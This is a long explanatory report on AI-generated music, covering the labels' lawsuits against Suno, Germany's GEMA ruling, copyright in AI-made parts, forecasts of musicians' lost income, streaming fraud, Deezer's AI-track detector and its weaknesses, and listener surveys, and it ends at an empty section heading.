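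That argument has a weakness, because a person who imitates a record by replaying the parts hasn't copied the recording, whereas Suno has. The fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying, and if the copying enabled the competition, it isn't obvious why a judge should ignore that competition. But the labels also have to show that the competition depended on their recordings. If v6 really was trained only on licensed music and competes with human musicians as well as Suno's older models did, much of the competition would have happened without the unlicensed recordings. If v6 is noticeably worse, the labels have a better case.

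The labels will also need evidence of lost sales or plays. Their second complaint cites Deezer's report that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Uploads measure how much music people make with AI, but they don't show whether anyone plays those tracks instead of the labels' recordings.

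Lost licence fees are a simpler kind of harm, but counting them can be circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law required the copier to pay one, which is what the judge has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees for this reason. Sony may do better in New York, where the federal appeals court held in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) that judges could count fees from licensing markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Udio has licences from Universal, Warner and many independents, so it would struggle to argue that no such market exists.

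### Why the earlier AI rulings don't settle the music cases

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes the two California decisions of June 2025 and a later one by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. Alsup found that training on books was "spectacularly" transformative, but he did not excuse Anthropic's pirated copies, and the company settled with authors for $1.5 billion. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of market harm, but he said that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal.

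On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a competing legal research service. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so Suno can still argue that its case is different. The labels can reply that Suno also copied material to build a competitor.

None of these rulings binds the judges in Massachusetts or New York, which are in other federal circuits. The facts also differ. Someone who wants background music for studying will often accept a substitute, while a reader who wants a particular novelist's next book may not. The labels can also cite actual licensing deals. Complete Music Update explains that Universal and Sony have a stronger case if they can show that Suno's downloads were unlawful, because Alsup treated pirated copies separately.

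The first American ruling on songs used to train AI may concern lyrics. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over about 500 songs used to train its chatbot, Claude. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to the argument that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude could be fair use. At a later hearing she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A ruling would be a limited guide to the Suno litigation, because lyrics are a small part of what people use Claude for, while Suno's whole business is music.

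### GEMA's case against Suno

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, based its case instead on Suno's outputs. Its staff typed the original lyrics of well-known songs into Suno, with each song's title and a style of music but no instructions about the tune. Suno produced recognisable versions of six songs, including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool".

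On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. The judges concluded that the versions of Suno's model at issue had memorised the songs, and that a memorised song counts as a copy even when the model stores it as probabilities. Because the training took place in the United States, they also applied the four-factor US fair use test and found no fair use. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), they distinguished the two California cases because nobody there had shown outputs that closely resembled the books. Green (2026) reports in *Humans 1, AI 0* that Suno said the ruling "rests on a fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and of US law, and was considering an appeal.

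The evidence is good for memorisation, since the staff supplied the words and Suno supplied the melody, but weaker for market harm. According to PPC Land, "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 identical prompts and "Big in Japan" took 124, while the others took between 4 and 14. The judges reasoned that, with 2.21 million visitors in a month, even one close copy in 176 prompts would have a significant effect. But that rate comes from people who deliberately entered the lyrics of a famous song. Most visitors presumably want something new, and a model is probably less likely to memorise an obscure song than a hit that appears many times in its training data.

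The judgment has no direct legal effect on the American cases, but it could influence how the labels argue them, because they have kept open the option of alleging that the generators' outputs infringe copyright.

### Who owns an AI-made part

Whoever wins these cases, a producer who keeps an AI-made part may not own the copyright in it. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that typing prompts doesn't normally make someone the author of the result, because prompts don't give the user enough control over it. Rewriting the prompt and choosing the best of many results doesn't change this. The Office says copyright can protect human work that remains perceptible in the output, as well as creative editing and arranging done afterwards.

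In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. A computer scientist had listed his AI system as the only author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The appeals court didn't say how much a person must contribute when they work with AI, so judges still have to decide that.

The producer who extended her drum loop and kept the model's trumpet would own the copyright in her drums, her bass line and probably her arrangement. She would not own the trumpet tune unless she had rewritten it enough to count as an author. When she registered the track, she would have to disclose the trumpet part and leave it out of her claim. If she hired a trumpeter to replay it, the new recording would have copyright, but the tune still wouldn't. Samuel Smith wrote the melodies he hummed into the software, so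 they are still his when they come back with other instruments.

This matters commercially to a producer like Dre, who hired live players partly so that other producers couldn't sample the same music. If he keeps a bass line that a model wrote, another producer may be free to play the same line on a different record, even though they can't sample Dre's recording of the whole track. A software company can promise users that they own what they make, but its contract can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

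### Copying, listening and licences

Critics of Dre's comparison point to the training data. Moog built a synthesizer from oscillators and filters without copying any records. Linn needed recordings for his drum machine, but he asked a drummer to make them. Suno copied millions of finished performances and built a business on them. *Poseidon v Suno* (2026), a complaint filed by an independent duo's company, argues that Suno's $2.45 billion valuation in November 2025 would have been impossible without other people's recordings.

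Defenders answer that musicians also learn from records. Dre learned from Parliament and Funkadelic, and nobody thinks he owes their members a fee for every song they influenced. Payment doesn't fully distinguish AI training from human learning, since a teenager can learn from the radio without paying. But a teenager doesn't make a permanent copy of everything she hears, and she would need 44 years of nonstop listening to get through the datasets in the hacked code. She also can't write songs for millions of customers at once. The comparison with learning is a reasonable defence of AI songs that copy no one, but it doesn't justify the way Suno obtained its recordings.

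Licences are a better answer because they would let AI companies keep the technology and pay for the music. They are also becoming more practical. In addition to the deals with Warner and BMG, GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files in July 2026, though that is far fewer than the tens of millions of recordings Suno says it used.

As with sampling, though, a licence pays the owner of a recording and not necessarily the musicians who played on it. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians has sued both companies over money from their AI settlements. Isbell and the other plaintiffs argue that a label's licence doesn't cover a musician's identity, and that v6 still produces accordion-led folk-punk when a user types in the name of Franz Nicolay, one of the musicians suing. Suno replies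 that it turns artists' names into general musical descriptions, according to Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026).

A licence also wouldn't help a session player who loses work to the software, but it would answer the objection that AI companies use recordings without permission. A producer who uses a fully licensed model is in much the same position as one who clears a sample. Anyone using an unlicensed model relies on a defence that no American court has yet accepted for music. Dre hasn't named his software, so he could be in either position.

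## What is known about AI music and musicians' income

Dre guessed that people who see AI as a threat have "trouble creating", but he didn't say what it might threaten. AI could endanger star producers' careers, working musicians' incomes or the making of good music, and could easily harm one without the others. Most of the numbers in this debate are about working musicians. The best known comes from a forecast that AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. So far AI has taken a much smaller share of streaming money than the forecast predicted. Its effect on commissioned music and session work may well be larger, but there is little evidence about it.

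### How the consultants arrived at 24 percent

The forecast comes from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which the consulting firm PMP Strategy produced for CISAC, the international body for the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers. The firm calls its view independent, but CISAC's staff and member societies helped build and check the assumptions. CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". It therefore wanted a particular message, which is a good reason to examine how the firm calculated the forecast.

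They interviewed about 50 people from music, film, technology and related fields between July and September 2024, and held workshops with CISAC's members and other experts. The calculation for music had four steps:

1. They divided the royalties that the societies collect into streams, such as digital services and television.
2. They projected each stream to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist.
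3. They estimated how much of each stream fully AI-generated music would take from human work.
4. They added up the losses.

| Royalties from | Estimated loss in 2028 | Where AI music would replace human music |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 30% | Social media posts, streamed films, video games and mood playlists |
| Television and radio | 22% | Background music, mainly in cheaper programmes |
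| Live and background music | 22% | Shops, restaurants and other public places |
| CDs and video | 21% | Video games |

The losses come to about €4 billion a year. This figure depends most on the percentages in the table, which the consultants based on the interviews and workshops, not on sales or listening data. The percentages are informed guesses, mostly by people who work in the industry at risk.

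UN News (2026) reported the result as a warning that music creators' revenues could fall by 24 percent. That figure is the difference between projected revenues in 2028 with AI and without it. If €4 billion is 24 percent of the total, creators would receive about €17 billion without AI and about €13 billion with it. The societies collected €12.59 billion for music in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. On these figures, creators would earn roughly as much in 2028 as they did in 2024, before inflation. They would suffer a serious loss of several years' growth rather than a 24 percent cut from their 2024 income.

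The study also leaves out many musicians' income because it covers only royalties that the societies collect, not a session drummer's fee or a band's concert income. It counts only fully AI-generated tracks as competition, so it includes no loss when a producer runs his own beat through a model, as Dre seems to, even if the producer would otherwise have hired a bassist.

GEMA and its French counterpart, Sacem, had earlier forecast that the loss would be 27 percent by 2028, according to TRENDS MENA's *Over 70 percent of musicians fear AI, says French-German study*. The two forecasts are similar, but this is only weak confirmation because they come from the same kind of organisation.

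### What AI tracks have earned from streaming

PMP Strategy projected that AI music would bring in about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025 and 18 percent in 2028. The best measurement so far is much lower, with AI tracks earning about 0.3 percent of Spotify's payouts, or $13.4 million, from January to May 2026. It comes from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), which used Deezer's AI labels to classify 40.7 million Spotify tracks released since January 2024 and estimated royalties from play counts.

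This estimate is probably too low. The researchers' data on new releases stop in November 2025 and so exclude most songs from 2026, and Deezer's software can miss disguised AI tracks. The researchers also had to treat every play as equally valuable, although royalties vary by country. But the true share would have to be more than 16 times higher to reach even the forecast for 2025. AI music's share of listening is also low on Apple Music. Oliver Schusser, an Apple Music executive, said that more than a third of the tracks delivered there were fully AI but that they got less than 0.5 percent of listening, according to giacomo.mov (2026), in *AI Music Now Half of All Streaming Uploads*.

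Total income has kept growing. *Global Music Report 2026* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that recorded-music revenue rose 6.4 percent in 2025, to $31.7 billion. CISAC's latest figure for creators' royalties, which includes other arts, rose about 11 percent, though a one-off boost at an American licensing body contributed to the increase (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). This growth doesn't refute PMP Strategy's forecast, which allowed for it, and these totals don't show which musicians received the money.

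The 0.3 percent figure has the same limitation. Spotify divides its royalties by share of plays, so a musician whose plays hold steady would lose about $3 in every $1,000. But suppose all the AI plays replaced relaxing piano music, and this genre would otherwise have earned 3 percent of royalties. Its pianists would then lose a tenth of their streaming income, and almost everyone else would lose nothing. PMP Strategy expected the damage to streaming to fall mainly on mood playlists.

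### Commissions and session work

Less than a quarter of the forecast loss, about €0.9 billion, comes from music streaming. Much of the rest comes from background music, which Spotify's play counts don't capture. If a company uses AI to generate music for an advertisement instead of commissioning it, no streaming service records the composer's loss. PMP Strategy expected AI to account for about 60 percent of revenue from stock-music libraries by 2028, three times its share of ordinary streaming.

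Some of this demand already exists. Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026) describes an Adobe-supported survey of 1,003 people who work with music and video. About a third had published something with AI-generated music as the final audio track. The survey doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have paid a composer. Some might have used a free track or a song that was popular on social media.

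A survey by Moises and Water & Music offers the best support for Dre's optimism. Among musicians who earn money from music, 26 percent said AI had increased their income, fewer than 4 percent said it had reduced it, and 56 percent saw no change. Moises sells AI music software, so the survey may have reached an unusually enthusiastic group. The survey also found that 19.7 percent of 1,021 AI users had cut their costs for studio time or session musicians. Those savings can reduce other musicians' income, but musicians who lose work this way may not know that AI was the reason. The income figures also leave out anyone who has given up music altogether.

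Gallup found that wages in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI had not fallen as sharply as many people expected. Music directors and composers score about 0.70 on the exposure index it used, which means a large share of their tasks overlap with what AI can do. The index dates from 2024 and measures exposure to language models, not music generators. Income can also fall while wages stay the same. A freelance composer who gets four commissions instead of ten, at the same fee, loses more than half her income.

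### AI acts in the charts and the SlopTracker estimate

A few AI acts have become popular quickly. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) reports that The Velvet Sundown had close to a million Spotify listeners within a few weeks, whereas a human artist often needs six months to a year to see results there. Digital Journal (2025) reports an estimate that Blow Records, an AI act that released its first track at the end of June 2025, had earned about £123,000 by mid-October.

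SlopTracker, a website that tries to total AI artists' earnings, has estimated that 49 uploaders earned about $2.5 million from Spotify. Bandwagon Asia's *This site exposes how AI artists are cashing in on Spotify* reports slightly different figures from the site, with 50 artists earning $2.7 million in total and almost $312,000 a month. Breaking Rust accounted for more than $297,000 of the total. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* quotes the site's figure of $0.1188 a second, which is equivalent to about $312,000 a month.

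Thalamin, who makes Native American flute music with his father, created SlopTracker. iMusician's *Slop Tracker Website Tracks How Much Streaming Revenue Is Allocated To AI* (2026) explains that the site estimates earnings from each profile's ten most popular songs. It finds the profiles through audio analysis and clues such as a thin biography or a large catalogue uploaded in a short time, according to Hypebot's *Want to Track How Much Money 'AI Slop' Drains From Artist Royalties?*. The detector can be wrong, and according to SlopTracker, mastering (the final polish on a recording) can affect its results.

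The $2.5 million is the songs' total earnings so far, not one year's income, and it excludes AI acts that aren't on the list. Wu and colleagues' total works out at about $2.7 million a month, nearly nine times SlopTracker's monthly figure. But Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, according to IBA Global Insight's *Music matters*, so the listed acts receive about 3 cents of every $100 Spotify pays out. SlopTracker describes this money as drained from real artists. It does come out of other rights holders' share, but they include record companies, and some of the people behind AI acts write their own lyrics.

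### Newcomers and the size of the market

AI could also create music that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Time's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026) distinguishes scammers from aspiring songwriters such as Telisha Jones, who used AI to create the singer Xania Monet. An AI track doesn't take work from any musician if the songwriter could never have afforded a singer and a band, or if it was made for a student film with no music budget. *Towards Responsible AI Music* (2025) notes that earlier automation increased the number of musicians and changed how they shared the income. Wu and colleagues found 266,090 artists on Spotify who had released only AI tracks, although one person can run many profiles.

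PMP Strategy projected that AI would add €1.4 billion to the streaming market in 2028 but take about €10 billion from human-made music. That ratio is a guess, and the true one could be better for musicians.

Few AI tracks have attracted many listeners. By early November 2025, more than 40 percent of new releases on Spotify were AI-generated. Yet 92.7 percent of the AI tracks that Wu and colleagues followed in 2026 got fewer than 1,000 plays in five months, too few to earn royalties, compared with 67.5 percent of human-made tracks. Of the AI tracks with enough plays to earn royalties, about three quarters made less than $10, and only 1,632 made more than $1,000.

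There are striking exceptions, but some are doubtful. Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* includes a retired teacher with four million followers and Masters of Prophecy, whose YouTube channel went from fewer than 300 subscribers to more than 100,000 in a day without posting anything new. AI has clearly made it cheaper for newcomers to release music, which many will enjoy whether or not they earn anything, but it has not made earning a living much easier.

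### Skill and exposure to lost income

Star producers have the least to fear from AI music. Artists hire Dr. Dre partly for his name, which an equally good AI-generated beat would not carry.

The evidence on good music is indirect, but it doesn't suggest that listeners are abandoning human artists. Wu and colleagues compared the songs that artists released before and after their first big hit. Human artists' later songs typically got 16 times as many plays a day as their earlier ones, while AI acts' later songs got five times as many. People apparently want more from a human artist they have discovered. Popularity is a poor measure of quality, though, and the harm could come slowly. If session and background work pays for the years in which musicians become good, losing it could mean fewer great players later.

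Working musicians' income is at more risk, and skill protects them only partly. Their risk depends more on whether the buyer wants a particular musician or just suitable music. A supermarket may be happy to replace a composer's excellent music with adequate music that costs almost nothing. A mediocre singer with devoted fans is safer, because those fans want to hear her.

Skill sometimes increases a musician's risk of losing income to AI. Scott Woodruff, who records as Stick Figure, released the reggae song "Angels Above Me" in 2019. In 2026, an AI-generated techno version reached number one on iTunes in six countries and earned tens of thousands of dollars for anonymous uploaders, according to The AI Musicpreneur. Woodruff received nothing until he took steps to redirect the rights. He had no trouble creating music, and the uploaders copied his song because it was good.

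Dre's explanation also fits badly with how common the worry is. In the Sacem and GEMA survey of more than 15,000 people in the industry, 71 percent feared that AI would make it impossible to earn a living from music, and 35 percent already used it. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 6 percent used AI and also had this fear.

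## Deezer's detection of AI tracks and fraudulent streams

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. Fully AI-generated tracks now make up about half of the music it receives on its busiest days for AI uploads, but only 1 to 3 percent of its streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that people used bots or other manipulation to generate plays and collect royalties. The 85 percent is a share of streams, not tracks, so the share of AI tracks involved in fraud may be different.

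### Uploads since January 2025

When Deezer launched its detection tool in January 2025, it found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The figures in between come from McEvoy's *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (2025), Deezer (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The number of other tracks, in the last column, is calculated. For example, 75,000 is 44 percent of about 170,000, which leaves 95,000 other tracks.

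| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | About 90,000 |

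The number of non-AI tracks has hardly changed, so AI music has added to ordinary releases rather than replacing them. AI uploads may have stopped growing over the summer, but Deezer reuses the notes at the end of its announcements, so the October figure could be a few months old.

Deezer also says it kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. It found 13.4 million of them in 2025, which leaves 28.6 million for the next eight months, or almost 118,000 a day. That is more than it says it receives each day, so it has probably also been finding AI tracks among its older music.

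Since January 2026 Deezer has sold its detector to other companies, and Billboard uses it to help identify AI tracks in its charts. Alarming figures help advertise the detector, but other estimates of AI's share are only somewhat lower. Apple Music's estimate is more than a third, and Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) gives a similar figure for the share of music released in July that used AI.

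### What the 85 percent figure means

Fraudsters are easy to catch when they have bots play one unknown song millions of times. McEvoy explains that they now generate huge numbers of songs and have bots play each one a few thousand times. A billion plays spread over 200,000 songs, for example, is only 5,000 plays each. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used hundreds of thousands of AI songs in this way. He pleaded guilty in 2026 to a scheme that brought in more than $8 million, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

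The 85 percent figure doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that people upload AI tracks primarily to commit fraud. Suppose hobbyists upload 900 AI songs that get 15,000 plays in total, and a fraudster uploads 100 and has bots play each one 850 times. The bots produce 85,000 of the 100,000 plays, or 85 percent, although hobbyists uploaded 90 percent of the songs. Deezer's statement that most AI tracks are never streamed also fits badly with its conclusion, since a fraudster earns nothing from a song with no streams.

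Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks, so fewer people hear them, while bots don't need recommendations. This probably makes the fraudulent share of the tracks' streams higher than it would be on a service that treated all music alike. It also makes the 1 to 3 percent of streams a poor measure of how much AI music people would play if Deezer recommended it.

Most of the fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025 were of tracks it had not identified as AI. About 8 percent of all its streams that year were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had received 3 percent of streams, and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, they would account for only about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points. The true figure was probably much lower, because AI tracks received only about 0.5 percent of streams in September 2025, according to Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025).

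### A royalty example

Streaming services usually divide a fixed sum, the royalty pool, by share of plays, so each uploader receives:

payment = pool × uploader's streams ÷ all streams that count

Suppose the pool is €1 million and human-made tracks get 100 million streams, all genuine. AI tracks get another 2 million, of which 85 percent, or 1.7 million, are fraudulent.

| | Streams that count | All AI uploaders receive | A human artist with 1 million streams receives |
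|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tracks | 100 million | €0 | €10,000 |
| AI tracks, nothing filtered | 102 million | €19,608 | €9,804 |
| AI tracks, fraudulent streams excluded | 100.3 million | €2,991 | €9,970 |

AI uploaders receive about €19,600 if the service filters nothing and about €3,000 if it excludes the fraudulent streams. The artist loses €196 in the first case and €30 in the second. Deezer pays for genuine plays of AI tracks, so the remaining €3,000 would go to uploaders whose AI songs people chose to play.

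Most of the saving comes from detecting false plays, which doesn't strictly require an AI-music detector. Deezer has used software since 2017 to look for suspicious content and user behaviour, and it refuses to pay for manipulated streams of any kind of music. Its real formula is also more complicated than the one above. Once an account passes 1,000 streams, further plays earn much less, so a fraudster needs many accounts.

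### The traces that generators leave

The decoder at the end of a typical music generator has to produce tens of thousands of numbers a second from far fewer, and the way it does this leaves a regular pattern of faint peaks in the sound. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), a paper by Deezer researchers, explains the cause:

1. A layer of the decoder stretches its input by putting zeros between the numbers. To stretch it eightfold, the layer inserts seven zeros after each number.
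2. Inserting zeros repeats the signal's spectrum (how much energy it has at each frequency) at regular intervals further up the frequency range.
3. The numbers inside the decoder usually don't average out to zero, which gives the original spectrum a peak at zero frequency. Every copy of the spectrum has the same peak.
4. The layer then smooths the result with a small filter, which is usually too simple to remove all the peaks.

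If a layer takes in 1,000 numbers a second and puts out 8,000, the peaks are at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 vibrations a second. Later layers copy these peaks along with the rest of the signal. Encodec, the type of audio compressor that MusicGen uses, has layers that stretch the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. This produces 161 peaks, which are 150 vibrations a second apart in the version that outputs 48,000 numbers a second.

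The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not the music it was trained on. The researchers trained another compressor, DAC, four times, using three collections of music and two random starting points for one of them. The peaks appeared in the same places each time.

To find the peaks, the researchers average a track's spectrum over its whole length, which blurs the melody and leaves the fixed peaks. They then subtract the smooth background and use a simple statistical model to compare what is left with known patterns. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) describes making the pattern clearer by taking the spectrum of the spectrum, which turns evenly spaced peaks into sharp spikes.

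This method may not help a court or a streaming service separate licensed AI music from unlicensed. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that Deezer built the detector partly in case it had to remove everything made with models trained on unlicensed music. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music, but if it kept its old decoder design, v6 songs will have peaks in the same places as the older songs.

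### Error rates, altered audio and new models

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. With 90,000 of each arriving every day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag up to 9 human-made ones, or up to about 3,300 a year. Outsiders can't easily check these rates, because the published method is only one part of the detector Deezer uses, according to *AI-Music Detection*, the code page by Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues.

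In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of the compressors that AI music generators use, and trained a model to tell the originals from the copies. The model was right 99.8 percent of the time. Because the originals and copies contained the same music, it couldn't have succeeded by learning, for instance, that classical pieces tend to be made by humans. But the research suggests that Deezer's detector would do much worse against someone trying to fool it.

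In a further test, shifting the pitch by up to two semitones, which anyone can do with free software, cut the detection rate for Encodec and DAC copies from over 99 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Background noise and heavy file compression also hid many copies, while reverberation had little effect. The model still recognised 99 percent of the real tracks, because it classifies everything as human unless it finds a trace it has been trained to detect. Altering audio therefore mostly helps AI uploaders avoid detection and rarely gets a human musician flagged.

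The model had the same trouble with unfamiliar generators. When the researchers trained it on one family of compressors and tested it on another, it usually detected almost nothing. The later peak-finding method did very well on two older versions of Suno absent from its training data, but caught only 40 percent of songs from an unfamiliar version of Udio. Retraining usually solves such problems, and Afchar and his colleagues compare this to updating antivirus software. They also criticise companies for selling closed detectors with high claimed accuracy, which Deezer now does itself.

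Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, partly solved the problem of detecting AI tracks that someone has sped up or slowed down. Playing a song 10 percent faster moves peaks at 6,000 and 8,000 vibrations a second to 6,600 and 8,800. The ratio between them stays the same, so on a logarithmic scale the pattern shifts without changing shape. Their detector slides a stored pattern until it fits, which also reveals how much the speed has changed. On altered Suno songs it scored 0.986 on a scale where 1 means no missed songs and no false alarms, compared with 0.675 for the older method. But when they shifted the pitch without changing the length, it scored only 0.279.

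These weaknesses also affect Deezer's statistics. Any AI track that its detector misses is counted as human-made, so the figures for AI uploads may well be too low.

### AI-assisted tracks

Deezer says it doesn't typically tag AI-assisted music. Moussallam was more cautious, telling TechRadar that he couldn't really say the system detects only fully AI-generated songs. The system measures how strong the traces of AI are in a song, but can't identify which parts they come from or whether a person wrote the lyrics. Deezer is working on detection for individual stems.

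To test mixed tracks for *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues took 240 multitrack recordings and replaced stems with copies that had passed through Encodec. They tried every combination, so a song with four stems gives 16 versions. They measured the AI share by energy, which grows with the square of a stem's amplitude, so loud parts count for more. If one of four stems is AI and has twice the amplitude of each of the others, the AI share is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 57 percent.

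A detector built to Deezer's published design typically gave mixes that were less than half AI a score near 0.05, where 1 means fully AI. Mixes that were more than 90 percent AI scored about 0.97. The detector picked up AI drums and guitar fairly reliably, but it often missed AI vocals and almost always missed AI bass. A similar model trained to estimate the AI share directly had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers used copies of human performances instead of stems from Suno or Udio and left out the usual studio effects, so the results may not apply to commercial records.

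If they do apply, Dre could keep an AI-generated bass line and Deezer's detector would probably miss it. It would find nothing in Samuel Smith's "Horizon", although he developed the piece with AI. If Suno re-created all the sound on a TaTa song, Deezer would probably tag it as AI even though Timbaland made the original demo. The detector looks for evidence of how the sound was made, which doesn't necessarily show who composed the music.

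### Tags, recommendations and deletion

Deezer has tagged albums containing AI tracks since June 2025. One detected track is enough for a tag, so some songs on a tagged album may be human-made. Deezer says that tagging whole albums reduces errors, but it is hard to see how, since a human-made album with twelve songs gives the detector twelve chances to tag it wrongly.

Deezer also leaves detected AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and doesn't pay for fraudulent streams. By the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results.

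On 21 July 2026 Deezer went further, announcing that it would delete AI tracks used for streaming fraud and AI tracks that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The notes to its April, July and October announcements all contain the same sentence saying that removing AI content would need "careful consideration". Deezer probably kept reusing old text, rather than retreating from its July decision in October. Its April page also gives an outdated fraud figure of 70 percent alongside the newer 85 percent.

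The two statements are also compatible if the careful consideration is about deleting AI music in general. The July policy leaves an AI track online if it has genuine listeners. This fits Moussallam's comments to TechRadar that Deezer is fighting people who use scripts to generate and upload thousands of songs, and that he has no objection to people using computers to make music for others.

The rule about unplayed tracks is harder on hobbyists. Deezer deletes their AI songs if nobody plays them within six months, and keeping the songs out of recommendations makes a play less likely. A human-made song can go unplayed for just as long and stay online. But the rule does little harm to listeners, and a hobbyist can avoid deletion by getting a single play.

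Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, warn that services should not automatically punish anyone based on a detection score alone, because a false accusation can cause a musician lasting damage. Deezer's deletion policy partly meets this standard, since it also requires evidence of fraud or six months without a play.

### The Ipsos surveys

Deezer's most quoted statistic is that 97 percent of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from a 2025 survey in which the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one real one to 9,000 people in eight countries. Deezer has repeated the result in several announcements without explaining what counted as failing, and news reports describe it differently. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* reports that 3 percent could tell the difference, while TechRepublic's *The Rising Challenge of Spotting AI-Generated Music* (2025)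 reports that 97 percent failed "to identify an AI-generated song", which could be a much easier test.

The expected score from guessing depends on the rules:

- If people had to label each song as AI or human and get all three right, coin tosses would succeed one time in eight, or 12.5 percent.
- If they only had to pick out the real song, guessing would succeed one time in three.
- If they could also answer "don't know", and chose among the three answers at random for each song, they would get all three right one time in 27, or 3.7 percent.

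A 3 percent success rate is far below the first two figures, so under either of those rules the songs must have misled people, perhaps because the real one sounded artificial. Under the third rule, the result is close to what guessing would produce. Three songs are too few to show how well people recognise AI music in general.

Ipsos surveyed another 9,000 people in the same countries in 2026, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Some of the questions allow a comparison:

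| Opinion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated songs should stay out of the main charts | 52% | 60% |
| AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music | 64% | 67% |
| AI will lead to more low-quality, generic music | 51% | 54% |
| I want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 73% | 72% |
| I would like to filter out fully AI-generated music (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |
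| I would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |

In 2026, 80 percent of respondents wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Deezer's detector can't reliably identify AI-assisted music, so labeling it would depend largely on musicians admitting that they had used AI.

Deezer also reports that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, while 57 percent of the people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one such track. These figures cover different groups, and a single AI track in a large collection is enough to put someone in the 57 percent. A few of the tracks may also be false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-made songs, someone with 1,000 of them has about a 10 percent chance of having at least one flagged.

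Only 35 percent of people in the 2026 Ipsos survey shared Dre's view that AI could be a valuable tool for making music. In the United States the figure fell from 54 to 37 percent in a year. More people, 45 percent, accepted their favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54 percent thought it unacceptable for the artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement.

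## Which streaming services remove AI music and which only label it

Among the services whose rules are clear, only the music store Bandcamp bans music for being AI-generated. Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer delete some AI tracks, but usually because of spam or fraud. Tidal keeps AI tracks online without paying for them, and YouTube Music labels them. The common report that most services are removing AI slop is therefore wrong if "removing" means deleting, but closer to the truth if it includes keeping tracks out of recommendations, as Spotify and Deezer do.

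### What each measure does to a track

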